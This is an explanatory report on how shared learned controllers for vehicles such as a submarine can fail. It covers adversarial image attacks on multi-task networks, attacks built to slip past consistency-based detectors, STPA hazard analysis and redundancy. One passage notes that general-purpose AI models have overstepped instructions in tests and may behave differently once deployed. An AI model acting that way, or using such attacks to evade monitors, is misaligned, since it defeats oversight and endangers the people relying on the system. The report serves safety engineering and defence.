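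Researchers have long disputed whether such accidents are unavoidable. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory holds that they are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where small problems escalate before people can work out a response. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that this theory neglects decisions made years earlier, when the military buys software and developers hear too little from its future users. It cites a Patriot failure in 1991, in which an Iraqi missile killed 28 soldiers. Specialists already knew about the timing error responsible and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent.

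The 2003 incidents support much of Ding's argument. Hawley found that operational tests had exposed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully corrected it and operators' training did not cover it. The space station failure fits the argument less well, because the designers had not foreseen that the command line could fail in this way. Coupling and poor development can both contribute to an accident. Better development might have removed the Yorktown's flaw, but coupling determined how much of the ship the flaw disabled.

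### Why these accidents cannot give a failure rate

The four accidents illustrate different mechanisms and were investigated or reported in unusual detail, but they are not a random sample. Estimating how often integrated systems fail would also require knowing how many similar systems ran safely, and for how long. To tell whether integration makes accidents more likely, researchers would need the same figures for federated systems, including accidents that better coordination could have prevented. The choice of cases also affects which danger looks most important. Including the Ariane 501 rocket failure and the Boeing 787 generator fault, for example, would draw more attention to software flaws shared by identical units.

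Qantas 72 is the only case with good exposure data. The ATSB knew of one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. That type of sensor unit had produced similar spikes three times in over 128 million hours of operation, and only one of those led to a dive. The dive rate was within the certification limit for an event of that severity. But a rate estimated from one event is very uncertain, and this one applies only to one flaw in one family of aircraft.

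Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on whether one counts engagements or flights. American units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, so the risk once the system fired was 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the risk to a friendly flight was roughly one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even a very unlikely mistake could be expected to kill someone.

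## What failure modes does a learned controller add?

A learned controller can fail in the ways that disabled the space station and the Yorktown, but it can also fail because of its training, even while all the hardware works. Most of the evidence for these training-related failures comes from multi-output image-processing networks, many designed for cars, so it applies to a submarine only by analogy.

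These networks usually have a shared part and several branches. The shared part turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. Each branch turns those numbers into one output, such as a steering angle or a map of distances. Sharing saves a lot of computing. *RobuMTL* (Shaffee and Reda, 2026) compared four separate networks, with 112.6 million adjustable parameters in total, to a shared network that did the same four tasks with 29.5 million.

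### One input can disturb every output

When an unfamiliar or manipulated input distorts the shared representation, every branch works from the distorted numbers. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (*UniAda*, 2026) tried to cause this in three driving networks that each control both steering and speed. They calculated how each pixel affected the two outputs, then repeatedly adjusted a faint pattern until it pushed both outputs in a chosen direction across most frames of a recorded drive. The pattern could change a pixel by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. Depending on the network, it shifted steering by 3.5 to 29 degrees and speed by 11 to 22 km/h on average.

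The researchers had full access to the networks and fitted each pattern to its video. No car responded to the altered commands, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a pattern would cause a crash. Attackers outside a laboratory may have cruder methods. *AD²* (2026) describes two physical methods, sound that blurs a camera's images and electromagnetic interference that distorts them.

*Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that damage from an attack on one output spread more to the others when tasks shared layers, though the increase varied widely with the output attacked. The networks were trained on indoor photographs to label objects, estimate distances and estimate the orientation of surfaces. Some shared all their main layers between the tasks and others shared none. The researchers attacked one output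 at a time, then divided the average damage to the other outputs by the damage to the target. Compared with separate networks, full sharing raised this ratio from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on object labelling and from 0.17 to 0.53 for surface orientation, but only from 0.08 to 0.15 for distance.

Adding sensors doesn't necessarily help if they all feed the same representation. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to attack driving models that combine language with six camera views. According to the report, coordinated changes to the images could influence the representation the cameras shared. Words visible in the scene could also sway the models, particularly when the same words appeared in several views.

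A learned controller can fail in unfamiliar traffic even when nobody has manipulated its input images. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, in scenes based on more than 500 real driving segments, with simulated cars that cut in or braked suddenly. Both models performed notably worse than in steady traffic. In one scene that both had passed without the aggressive cars, UniAD began to swerve away but still crashed. The tests did not include separate networks for comparison, so they do not show whether sharing one network among several functions contributed to the failures.

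### Does sharing make a network more or less robust?

Sharing could also make an attack harder, because one change to the input has to harm several outputs at once. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that networks are vulnerable partly because developers train them on too few tasks. Their theory predicts how much an attack raises the average error over *M* equally weighted tasks. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, the prediction simplifies to:

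rise in error ≈ *K* × √[(1 + (*M* − 1)ρ) / *M*]

*K* depends on the tasks and the size of the attack. The correlation ρ describes how far the same change to the input harms both tasks in a pair. Training on four tasks instead of one halves the rise in error if the tasks are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but gives no protection if they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). On the submarine, the motor, sonar and weapons commands could all depend on the estimated position of a nearby vessel, so their errors would probably be correlated and the protection would be weak.

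Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested the claim on 935 networks trained on combinations of 11 image tasks. The benefit appeared when they limited the total change to an image, but did not appear reliably when they limited the change to each pixel. They concluded that the number of tasks matters less than how fragile each one is, and that adding a fragile task can weaken the whole network. In their examples, object labelling was the main task that did this. *GAT* (2023) later reported that extra tasks can improve robustness when developers also train the network on manipulated images.

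The experiments by Zhang, Liu and colleagues point in both directions. They concluded that sharing undermines robustness, which fits their networks with three outputs better than those with five. Even with three outputs, the damage did not grow steadily with sharing. Two networks that shared very little lost more than 120% of their performance, which was worse than the fully shared network. (A loss can exceed 100% because an error can more than double.)

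Bad weather is a different test from images designed to fool a network. When Shaffee and Reda trained and tested networks on images with simulated rain, snow, fog, noise and blur, the ordinary shared network did slightly worse than separate ones. In rain and fog together, a shared network with small add-on modules did better on average than the separate networks. But nearly all of that gain came from one output, surface orientation, where its error was less than a quarter of the separate network's. It was slightly worse at labelling objects.

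| Study | Condition | Shared network compared with separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ghamizi and colleagues | Attack on one output of a larger network | More vulnerable in 80% of cases |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, three outputs | Attack on all outputs | Lost 109% of performance, against 88% |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, five outputs | Attack on all outputs | Lost 193%, against 270% |
| Shaffee and Reda, four outputs | Clean and degraded images | 2.6% worse on average |
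| Shaffee and Reda, four outputs | Rain and fog together | 16% better on average |

The studies used different tasks, networks and measures, so their percentages are not comparable. Together they show that sharing neither always helps nor always harms. A developer would have to measure its effect on each function in the particular set, because an average could hide one that got worse.

### What a joint model can do better

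A model that receives several kinds of data can learn to use one sensor to correct another. If silt blocks a submarine's camera, for example, the model can rely more on sonar. Extra outputs can also help. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that training a network to map its surroundings as well as detect objects can make it more robust when something blocks the view or messages from other vehicles arrive damaged.

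This ability has limits. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested ten driving-perception models that combine sensors, using 16 kinds of corruption, and found that performance dropped significantly. Combining sensors also creates problems, such as readings that arrive at different times or no longer line up.

The strongest case for a joint controller is an emergency that affects several functions. In a submarine fire, the fans can feed the flames, the crew needs breathable air, and the vessel may need full power to reach the surface. Separate controllers might each do their job correctly and still interfere with each other. A joint controller could stop the fans in the burning compartment, keep air moving elsewhere and reserve power for the motors. Programmers could write that plan as ordinary rules, so a learned model adds most where emergencies combine in too many ways to list. Developers are likely to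 have the least training data for those same combinations.

### A wrong estimate can produce consistent commands

Engineers often detect errors by comparing functions. If the sonar reports open water while the propulsion controller reverses to avoid a collision, at least one of them is wrong. On the submarine with one model, however, a false contact would affect the motor, sonar and torpedo commands together. The commands would be consistent with each other, so comparing them would reveal no conflict.

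Recent work shows that comparing outputs can still catch many attacks. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) paired networks that draw boxes around objects with networks that trace their outlines. For each image, they calculated the share of each network's objects that the other network also found in the same place and with the same label. If one network finds ten objects, the other finds eight and six match, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75. The harmonic mean, a type of average, combines these into a consistency score of 0.67. A low score marks the image as suspicious.

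The experiment tested 30 pairs of networks using attacks on 1,000 road images. Every pair scored above 85% on a measure of how well the check separated manipulated images from clean ones, where 50% is no better than chance. The best pairs reached 99.9%. Even when an attack made both networks fail, they tended to report different false objects.

The researchers then designed an attack that tried to keep the two outputs consistent. For one pair, this attack raised the consistency score to 0.52, from 0.34 under an attack on both networks that ignored consistency. Clean images scored 0.91. The check still scored 95% against the hardest version of the attack they reported.

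These results weaken the claim that cross-checks are useless against manipulated inputs, but the submarine is a harder case. Chen and colleagues used two separate networks that both identified and located objects. A motor command and a torpedo command control different things, so there is less to compare. The attacks in the study also caused gross errors, whereas a single believable mistake, such as the wrong label on a real boat, would leave much less inconsistency to detect.

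An attacker can also degrade one chosen output while the others stay as good as before or improve, using a method presented in *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024). A crew that saw accurate depth and speed readings might reasonably trust the same model's identification of a contact, but those readings would not be evidence that the identification was correct.

### One objective can trade safety between functions

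Training needs a number to improve. For a network with several outputs, developers usually calculate an error for each task, multiply it by a weight and add up the results:

total error = *w*₁ × error₁ + *w*₂ × error₂ + …

Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the total. Suppose a change lowers the sonar error by 0.10 and raises the atmosphere error by 0.05. With equal weights, the total falls, so training favours the change even though it makes the air supply less safe.

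Rare events make this worse. A spurious launch may appear so seldom in the training data that preventing it barely lowers the total. Developers can weight spurious launches more heavily, but training can still produce a controller that carries some risk of one in exchange for enough improvement elsewhere. A separate rule that blocks every launch without a human order prevents that tradeoff.

Driving networks show such losses. YOLOP detects vehicles, drivable road and lane lines with one network. *RMT-PPAD* (2025) points out that in the YOLOP developers' own comparison, joint training lowered every measure except the share of vehicles found. Researchers have devised training methods to reduce conflicts between tasks, but these don't always succeed. Shaffee and Reda tried three on a set of indoor images, and the shared networks performed 6% to 8% below separate ones on average. The loss is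 not inevitable, since their own design, which selects add-on modules to suit the weather, did almost 10% better than separate networks.

Adjusting the weights can also make a network look safer than it is. In one network that Ghamizi and colleagues trained to estimate depth and label objects, a standard attack raised the depth error by 574% with equal weights but only 125% with tuned weights. A stronger attack, which adjusts its own step size, raised the error by about 1,700% with equal weights and 1,800% with tuned weights. Tuning had made the network harder to attack with the weaker method, but not robust.

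Deciding what the total should contain is harder. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that safety can involve several goals that conflict or have no common scale. On the submarine, someone would have to decide how much extra risk of detection by an enemy to accept for a given reduction in the risk of bad air. The engineers and the captain face that choice openly in a federated design, but in a joint model the choice of weights can settle it before the vessel sails, without anyone having discussed it in those terms.

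### Retraining one function changes the others

On the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, vendors can update the mission software without changing the code that keeps the jet in the air. A shared network doesn't separate its functions this way, so developers who retrain it to recognise a new type of ship may change parameters that the propulsion and atmosphere branches also use.

Shaffee and Reda noticed this kind of side effect when they trained modules for particular conditions. Training only on noisy or blurred images made the network worse at estimating surface orientation, and mixing in other images helped. They mention this in passing and don't report how much worse the estimates became.

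Developers can avoid the problem by freezing the shared layers and retraining only the branch that needs to change. The other branches then behave exactly as before, but the frozen layers may not suit the new conditions. In the same study, a network performed 13.3% below separate networks when only its branches had adapted to bad weather, and 2.6% below when the whole network had adapted.

Training a shared network to resist attacks on one task can also protect it against attacks on another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues retrained a shared network on images manipulated to upset its estimates of surface orientation. Attacks on its distance estimates had cut the network's average performance by 106% before the retraining, and cut it by 26% afterwards. But hardening a network can make it less accurate on clean images. When Chen and colleagues hardened a single-task object detector, its score under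 attack rose from 0.2 to 6.2 out of 100, and its score on clean images fell from 30.2 to 19.8.

None of these experiments updated one function of a working vehicle and then measured all the others, but they show that the size and even the direction of a side effect are hard to predict. After any change to the shared layers, engineers would have to retest every function, including those they didn't mean to change.

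### Errors can arrive without a fault signal

A learned controller that has misread a situation still sends well-formed commands on time, unlike a crashed computer, which stops sending commands, or a broken sensor, which may go silent. The controller's hardware passes every self-test because none of it is broken. The false data on Qantas flight 72 also arrived without a warning, but the computers on that flight had two good units to compare it with.

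A learned controller's confidence does not reliably indicate whether its answer is right. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety in deep-learning-powered autonomous*, note that a small malicious change to an input can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. External monitoring is also limited, because a monitor watching a system in operation usually has no access to the correct answer (*Science of Safe AI*).

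Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why this undermines the usual defences. Engineers can build a system that tolerates errors only if they can define an error well enough to recognise it. Too much carbon dioxide is easy to define and a gas meter can detect it, but no similar instrument can check whether a contact is a warship. Such a check would need its own way of perceiving the contact, which may well be another learned model that could make the same mistake.

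A joint controller's errors are therefore easier to detect in some functions than in others. Instruments independent of the model can check the air, depth and shaft speed. Errors in identifying objects or predicting another vessel's actions are much harder to detect, and on the submarine these are the errors that could lead to an attack on the wrong target.

A learned controller can also give the right command too late, such as reversing the motors only after a collision. According to Nesti and colleagues, the processors and software that run neural networks are designed for good average speed, so the slowest responses can take much longer than usual. Running several networks on one processor makes the delays even less predictable.

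### One intrusion can reach every function

On a federated submarine, an intruder who takes over the sonar computer still has to break into the weapons computer. If one program commands everything, a single break-in may be enough. Neural networks make that break-in easier to attempt. Nesti and colleagues point out that these networks typically run on large general-purpose software packages with many outside components, under an operating system such as Linux, and that the packages' developers did not follow safety-critical programming practices.

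Their remedy is to give only a separate, protected section of the same chip direct access to the sensors and motors. The network can only propose commands to that section. The researchers tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and it coped with unsafe behaviour by the network. A compromised network could still propose commands that look reasonable, so the protected section limits the damage from an intrusion but can't rule it out.

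If developers build the controller on a general-purpose AI model, it might exceed its authority even without an intruder. Such models have sometimes overstepped their instructions in tests, and a model may behave differently in service than under test. Developers therefore should not rely on instructions alone to limit what a model does. On the submarine, a model assigned only to the air supply should have no connection through which it could launch a torpedo.

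## How do engineers find dangerous combinations of failures?

Engineers start looking for dangerous combinations before they choose the computers, because moving a function to separate hardware costs less during design than after the vehicle is built. They use hazard analysis, a structured search for conditions that could kill people or destroy the vehicle. In one method, they assume that functions fail and trace the consequences. In another, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked.

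### Assuming that functions fail

NASA's guide by Hodson and colleagues calls the first method functional failure modes and effects analysis. Designers list every function that the vehicle's electronics must perform. They assume that each function is lost, and then that it malfunctions, and record the worst effect on the crew and the mission, the mission phase, and how long the effect takes to occur. That time later affects the choice of defence, since a failure that kills within seconds usually needs an automatic remedy, whereas the crew may be able to repair one that takes hours.

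The designers deliberately leave out how likely each failure is and what the design might do about it. An early estimate of likelihood can be badly wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it. An engineer who trusted the estimate would have had little reason to check what else would fail when a battery vented.

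Designers then examine failures in combination. On the submarine, each of the four functions can be working, lost or malfunctioning, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible states. Everything works in one of them, so 80 combinations remain:

- 8 affect one function
- 24 affect two
- 32 affect three
- 16 affect all four

With ten functions, the total would be 59,048, too many to discuss one by one. Designers could start with the 180 combinations that affect two functions, and treat any larger combination that contains a catastrophic pair as catastrophic too.

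The table lists four illustrative pairs of failures that the submarine's crew could probably survive separately but not together. Hodson and colleagues expect electronics designers to need help from safety engineers and mission planners, and a real table would need input from experienced submariners.

| Situation | Failures | How the crew copes with only one | Worst effect of both | Time to effect |
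|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under ice | Propulsion lost; atmosphere control lost | With good air, it waits for a repair; with propulsion, it heads for open water | The air becomes unbreathable before the vessel can surface | Hours |
| Below a shipping lane | Sonar lost; atmosphere control lost | With good air, it stays deep; with sonar, it picks a clear moment to surface | The vessel has to come up for air and hits a ship it could not detect | Hours |
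| Among other vessels | Sonar misses a contact; propulsion speeds up without an order | With sonar, it steers clear; at low speed, it has longer to notice the contact by other means | Collision at speed | Seconds to minutes |
| Near friendly ships | Sonar labels a friendly ship hostile; weapons control stops checking for a human order | The captain can question the label; without a hostile contact, nothing triggers a launch | A torpedo hits a friendly ship | Seconds to minutes |

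The situation matters as much as the failures. A submarine on the surface with its hatches open could lose atmosphere control without much danger.

### Spreading functions over separate regions

The results determine which functions must be able to fail independently. Under the guide's *f* + 1 rule, a design that survives one failure (*f* = 1) must spread the functions in each catastrophic combination over at least two fault containment regions. One controller on one computer puts all four functions in a single region, so it breaks the rule for every row of the table.

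The rule requires at least three computers, but not necessarily four. Propulsion, sonar and atmosphere control each form a dangerous pair with the other two, so no two of them can share a region. Based on these four rows alone, weapons control could share a region with propulsion or atmosphere control, but the rest of the 72 combinations that affect more than one function might rule that out.

Separating functions doesn't help with a failure that is catastrophic by itself, such as a spurious launch. Wherever the weapons program runs, one fault there could fire a torpedo. To prevent that, something in another region, such as a separate electrical switch, must be able to block the launch.

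Installing the same model on three computers, each able to run everything, could technically satisfy the rule, because Hodson and colleagues define the regions by shared hardware. But they also require a separate search for causes that could disable several regions at once, and list four sources: common software, common hardware, common physical space and common external resources. Software includes frameworks and compilers as well as programs, so three copies of one model count as common software. Hardware includes manufacturing techniques and calibration processes. The space station's power-off line in 2007 is an example of a common external resource. The guide does not present its list as complete, and shared training data could reasonably be added for learned controllers. NASA can accept some common causes, depending on a programme's risk tolerance, and engineers look for more of them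 as the design matures.

A shared model also changes which combinations engineers need to examine. In *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, Valiaveedu (2026) argues that risk analysts should treat AI as a dependent failure mode, one whose failures are tied to those of other parts. In his example, a ship's system mistakes an iceberg for floating debris and speeds up instead of avoiding it. This single mistake causes both failures in the third row of the table. The paper is conceptual and has no failure data, but the example shows why multiplying separate failure probabilities would understate the risk.

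For every entry in the table that could kill the crew, designers must then explain, with supporting data, how the finished design deals with the failure in the time available. If the vehicle must survive *f* failures, they repeat this for every dangerous combination of *f* functional failures. They can't rely on fault-tolerant subsystems alone, because these do not automatically make a fault-tolerant vehicle. They also can't count emergency systems, such as a launch abort, towards the requirement. By the same logic, a controller that one fault can disable would not be acceptable just because the submarine has escape equipment.

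### When every part works as designed

Some accidents happen even though no component has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as planned, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was between the dummy missile and the target. The software was designed to switch to another missile if the selected one was badly placed, so it fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew the software could do this.

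Thomas (2018) gives figures for another case, the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993. Thrust reversers are dangerous in flight, so the software checked for signs that the aircraft was on the ground, including a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg and wheels turning at 72 knots. The aircraft touched down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The software delayed the wheel brakes by 4 seconds and the reversers by 9. By then the aircraft had used 1,525 of the runway's 2,800 metres. Two people died. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons, which makes the reversers available sooner but on weaker evidence that the aircraft has landed.

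STPA, which Leveson developed, treats such accidents as control problems. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each process and what information comes back. Then they go through every command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe in one of four ways:

1. The controller does not give the command.
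2. The controller gives it.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas say these four types are provably complete. Even if they are right, analysts can still overlook a dangerous situation within one of the types.

On the submarine, STPA can reveal a conflict between sonar and propulsion. A joint controller could slow the shaft so that the sonar detects sounds better, which was one of the arguments for combining the two functions. But if the submerged submarine is slightly heavier than the water it displaces, slowing down too much will make it sink, because its fins need forward speed to produce lift. The crew can lighten it by pumping water out of its tanks, but this takes time.

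| How "slow the shaft" becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Shaft noise hides a ship ahead |
| Given | The vessel is heavy and close to the seabed, and needs its speed to hold its depth |
| Wrong time or order | The shaft slows before the pumps have lightened the vessel |
| Wrong duration | The shaft stays slow after the sonar has detected a ship on a collision course |

In the second row, the vessel sinks towards the seabed even though it is quiet enough for the sonar and the motor follows the controller's command. Analysts turn each entry into a constraint on the controller. For this entry, until the pumps have lightened the vessel, the controller must not reduce speed below what the vessel needs to hold its depth.

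Next, analysts work out how a violation could happen. Leveson and Thomas say a common flaw is that a controller assumes an earlier command worked. The submarine's controller might order the pumps to run, receive no confirmation, and slow the shaft anyway. Its training could also have rewarded clear listening more than steady depth. Analysts look separately for reasons a correct command might have no effect, such as a jammed pump.

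A functional analysis would partly capture this hazard by including "propulsion malfunctions near the seabed", but it would be less likely to reveal that a working controller might cause the malfunction to help the sonar. Engineers need to know that cause to write a requirement that prevents it.

### Which method finds more?

Leveson and Thomas report that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the older methods found and many others, often involving software, and took much less time and money. In some cases, they write, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Such blind trials are persuasive evidence, but Leveson and Thomas do not say how many there were, and they refer readers to workshop presentations instead of setting out the results. Leveson also has a stake in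 the method.

The claim that STPA takes less work than older methods is also open to doubt. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which builds on STPA to analyse software with learned components, calls STPA labour-intensive and says it needs experts. Both descriptions could be accurate if the older methods take even more work.

Hodson and colleagues recommend using their functional analysis, which works upwards from individual failures, in addition to hazard analysis that works downwards from the worst outcomes. They argue that working downwards alone is not a practical way to find all the causes in a complex system. STPA also starts from the losses, so the same reasoning would support using both STPA and functional analysis on the submarine.

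### Hazard analysis of learned controllers

STPA can treat a neural network as a box that receives information and issues commands, so analysts can start before anyone has trained it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA this way to a proposed flight test. A network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one, while a runtime monitor adjusted the network's commands to prevent a collision or a departure from the permitted area. The candidate test aircraft were the X-62A and a Learjet, both with a safety pilot aboard and a separate system that could switch the experiment off.

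The researchers analysed the commands and information passing between the ground station, the two aircraft and the parts inside the aircraft controlled by a neural network. They described their work as the first use of STPA on a neural-network controller with a runtime monitor. The analysis produced safety requirements for the test, but it did not establish whether a trained network would meet them.

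*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied a similar analysis to general-purpose AI models and found several potentially unsafe versions of each control action it examined. These findings could help developers who want to build a controller on such a model, but they do not show how often the model would take the unsafe actions.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) studies a trained controller, a network that flew a simulated delivery drone through a forest. Conventional flight software has separate modules for jobs such as planning a path and controlling the motors, and analysts can examine each one. This network turned sensor readings directly into actions, so the researchers divided the mission into three phases instead: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then tested obstacle avoidance in increasingly strong wind.

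| Wind speed | Successful obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone often failed at 9 m/s because it corrected its path too weakly or too strongly. In still air it got past a single tree on all 20 flights, so these counted as successes, but the analysis showed that it broke the rule to stay at least 0.25 metres away.

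The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if other conditions closely matched those in its training. This conclusion is generous, because the drone sometimes failed at that speed. They added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report whether these changes worked. They acknowledged that their method can miss rare failures, that a simulation may leave out real dangers, and that linking failures to conditions such as wind does not fully explain the network's decisions.

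The approach would be harder to use on the submarine. A drone avoids trees and then lands, so analysts can study one task at a time. The submarine has to move, listen and supply air at the same time, even within a single phase of its voyage, so analysts would have to disturb several functions together. Five levels of disturbance for each of the four functions would give 625 combinations, and simulating each combination 20 times would take 12,500 runs per phase.

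## How much does redundancy help when the copies share a flaw?

When hazard analysis identifies a function the crew can't do without, designers usually give it several channels, each with its own computer, and use a majority vote of their outputs. The benefit depends on how often the channels fail together, and even a small overlap in their failures removes most of that benefit.

Suppose three channels run the submarine's atmosphere control, and the fans and scrubbers follow any two that agree. Each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the crew needs it. The vote fails if two channels fail while the third works, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail. If the channels fail independently, the probability is:

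3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

Voting would therefore reduce one failure in 1,000 to about three in a million.

### The beta-factor

Some causes disable every channel at once. Reliability engineers allow for them with the beta-factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that hit all the channels together. If each channel fails with probability *p*, shared failures contribute β*p*, and only the rest have to coincide by chance:

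probability that the vote fails ≈ β*p* + 3[(1 − β)*p*]²

With β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000027. The total is about 5 in 100,000, almost 18 times the figure for independent channels.

| β | Channel failures that hit all three | Failed votes per million occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3 |
| 0.003 | 3 in 1,000 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 53 |
| 1 | All | 1,000 |

Adding more channels hardly helps. With five channels and a majority vote, independent failures would defeat the system about once in 100 million occasions, but shared failures at β = 0.05 would still defeat it once in 20,000. Designers gain more by reducing β.

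The value of β depends on the cause of the failure. It may be small for worn parts in three computers in separate compartments, but it is 1 for a flaw in a program that all three run on the same readings. Suppose the submarine's learned model is wrong about the air supply on 100 occasions per million. Installing it on three computers cuts hardware failures from 1,000 per million occasions to about 3, but doesn't prevent any of the model's 100 errors.

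Engineers usually estimate β from a checklist that scores how well a design separates its channels, or from the operating records of similar equipment, which don't exist for a new kind of learned controller.

### Identical copies that failed alike

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and motion. One was active, and the other ran as a backup with the same hardware and software. Their program, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

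The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason, a fault in a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to shut down a unit and switch to its twin.

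The Boeing 787 had a similar weakness, which a laboratory test revealed before it caused an accident. Each of the aircraft's four main generator control units contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then stopped its generator. The 248 days match a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and overflows at 2³¹. If all four units had started at the same time, the aircraft could have lost all its alternating-current power at once, even in flight. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch the power off periodically until Boeing could supply new software.

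The 787's units would have failed together only if their counters had started together. Starting them on different days would have separated the failures without changing any code. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this data diversity, in which identical copies receive slightly different inputs or run in slightly different states. They cite records from Tandem computers, on which two loosely synchronised copies of the same software survived 82% of software failures. Many of those failures occurred only in an internal state that one copy was in and the other was not.

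Whether slightly different inputs keep redundant copies from failing together depends on the flaw. In one experiment, researchers slightly changed inputs that had made programs fail. Depending on the fault, the programs failed again 0% to 99% of the time. Ariane's two inertial reference units had little chance of avoiding a shared failure because both were measuring the same motion of the same rocket. Copies of a learned model might recover from a brief flicker in one camera, but a type of ship missing from the training data would be unfamiliar to every copy.

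### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

If identical programs share every flaw, an obvious alternative is to have separate teams write different ones. Engineers call this N-version programming. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the belief that such programs fail independently. (Nancy Leveson later developed STPA.)

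Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases. They compared the results with those of another program that had already run on several million cases.

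The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. The test for independence gave a value of 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

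About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. More than one programmer forgot a case when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not to the specification. The common faults they had analysed involved programmers from both universities, so attending the same classes does not explain them.

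Voting still helped. According to figures in the researchers' later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and a group of three failed 0.4 times in 10,000, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once in a million, around 40 times less often. In the beta-factor formula, the observed result corresponds to a β of about 0.055, close to the 0.05 used for the submarine. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

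### The defence of multi-version software

Several researchers associated with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), objected to the experiment, including Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped establish N-version programming. Their main arguments, which Knight and Leveson quote in their reply, were that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that students had written small programs for a class, with too little testing. In UCLA's own study, six teams each used a different programming language, and the researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

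Knight and Leveson answered that a count of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no test of independence in the published UCLA results. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

A later study by a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, weakens their case further. The group collected 20 programs from four universities, using a method close to UCLA's. These programs did not fail independently either, though groups of three failed about 30 times less often than single programs. Students wrote the programs in both experiments, so neither establishes how much redundancy would help when professional teams write them.

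The critics also objected to the definition of failure. They argued that a vote gives a wrong result only when several programs make similar errors, and that if all three give different answers, the system can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed to do its job.

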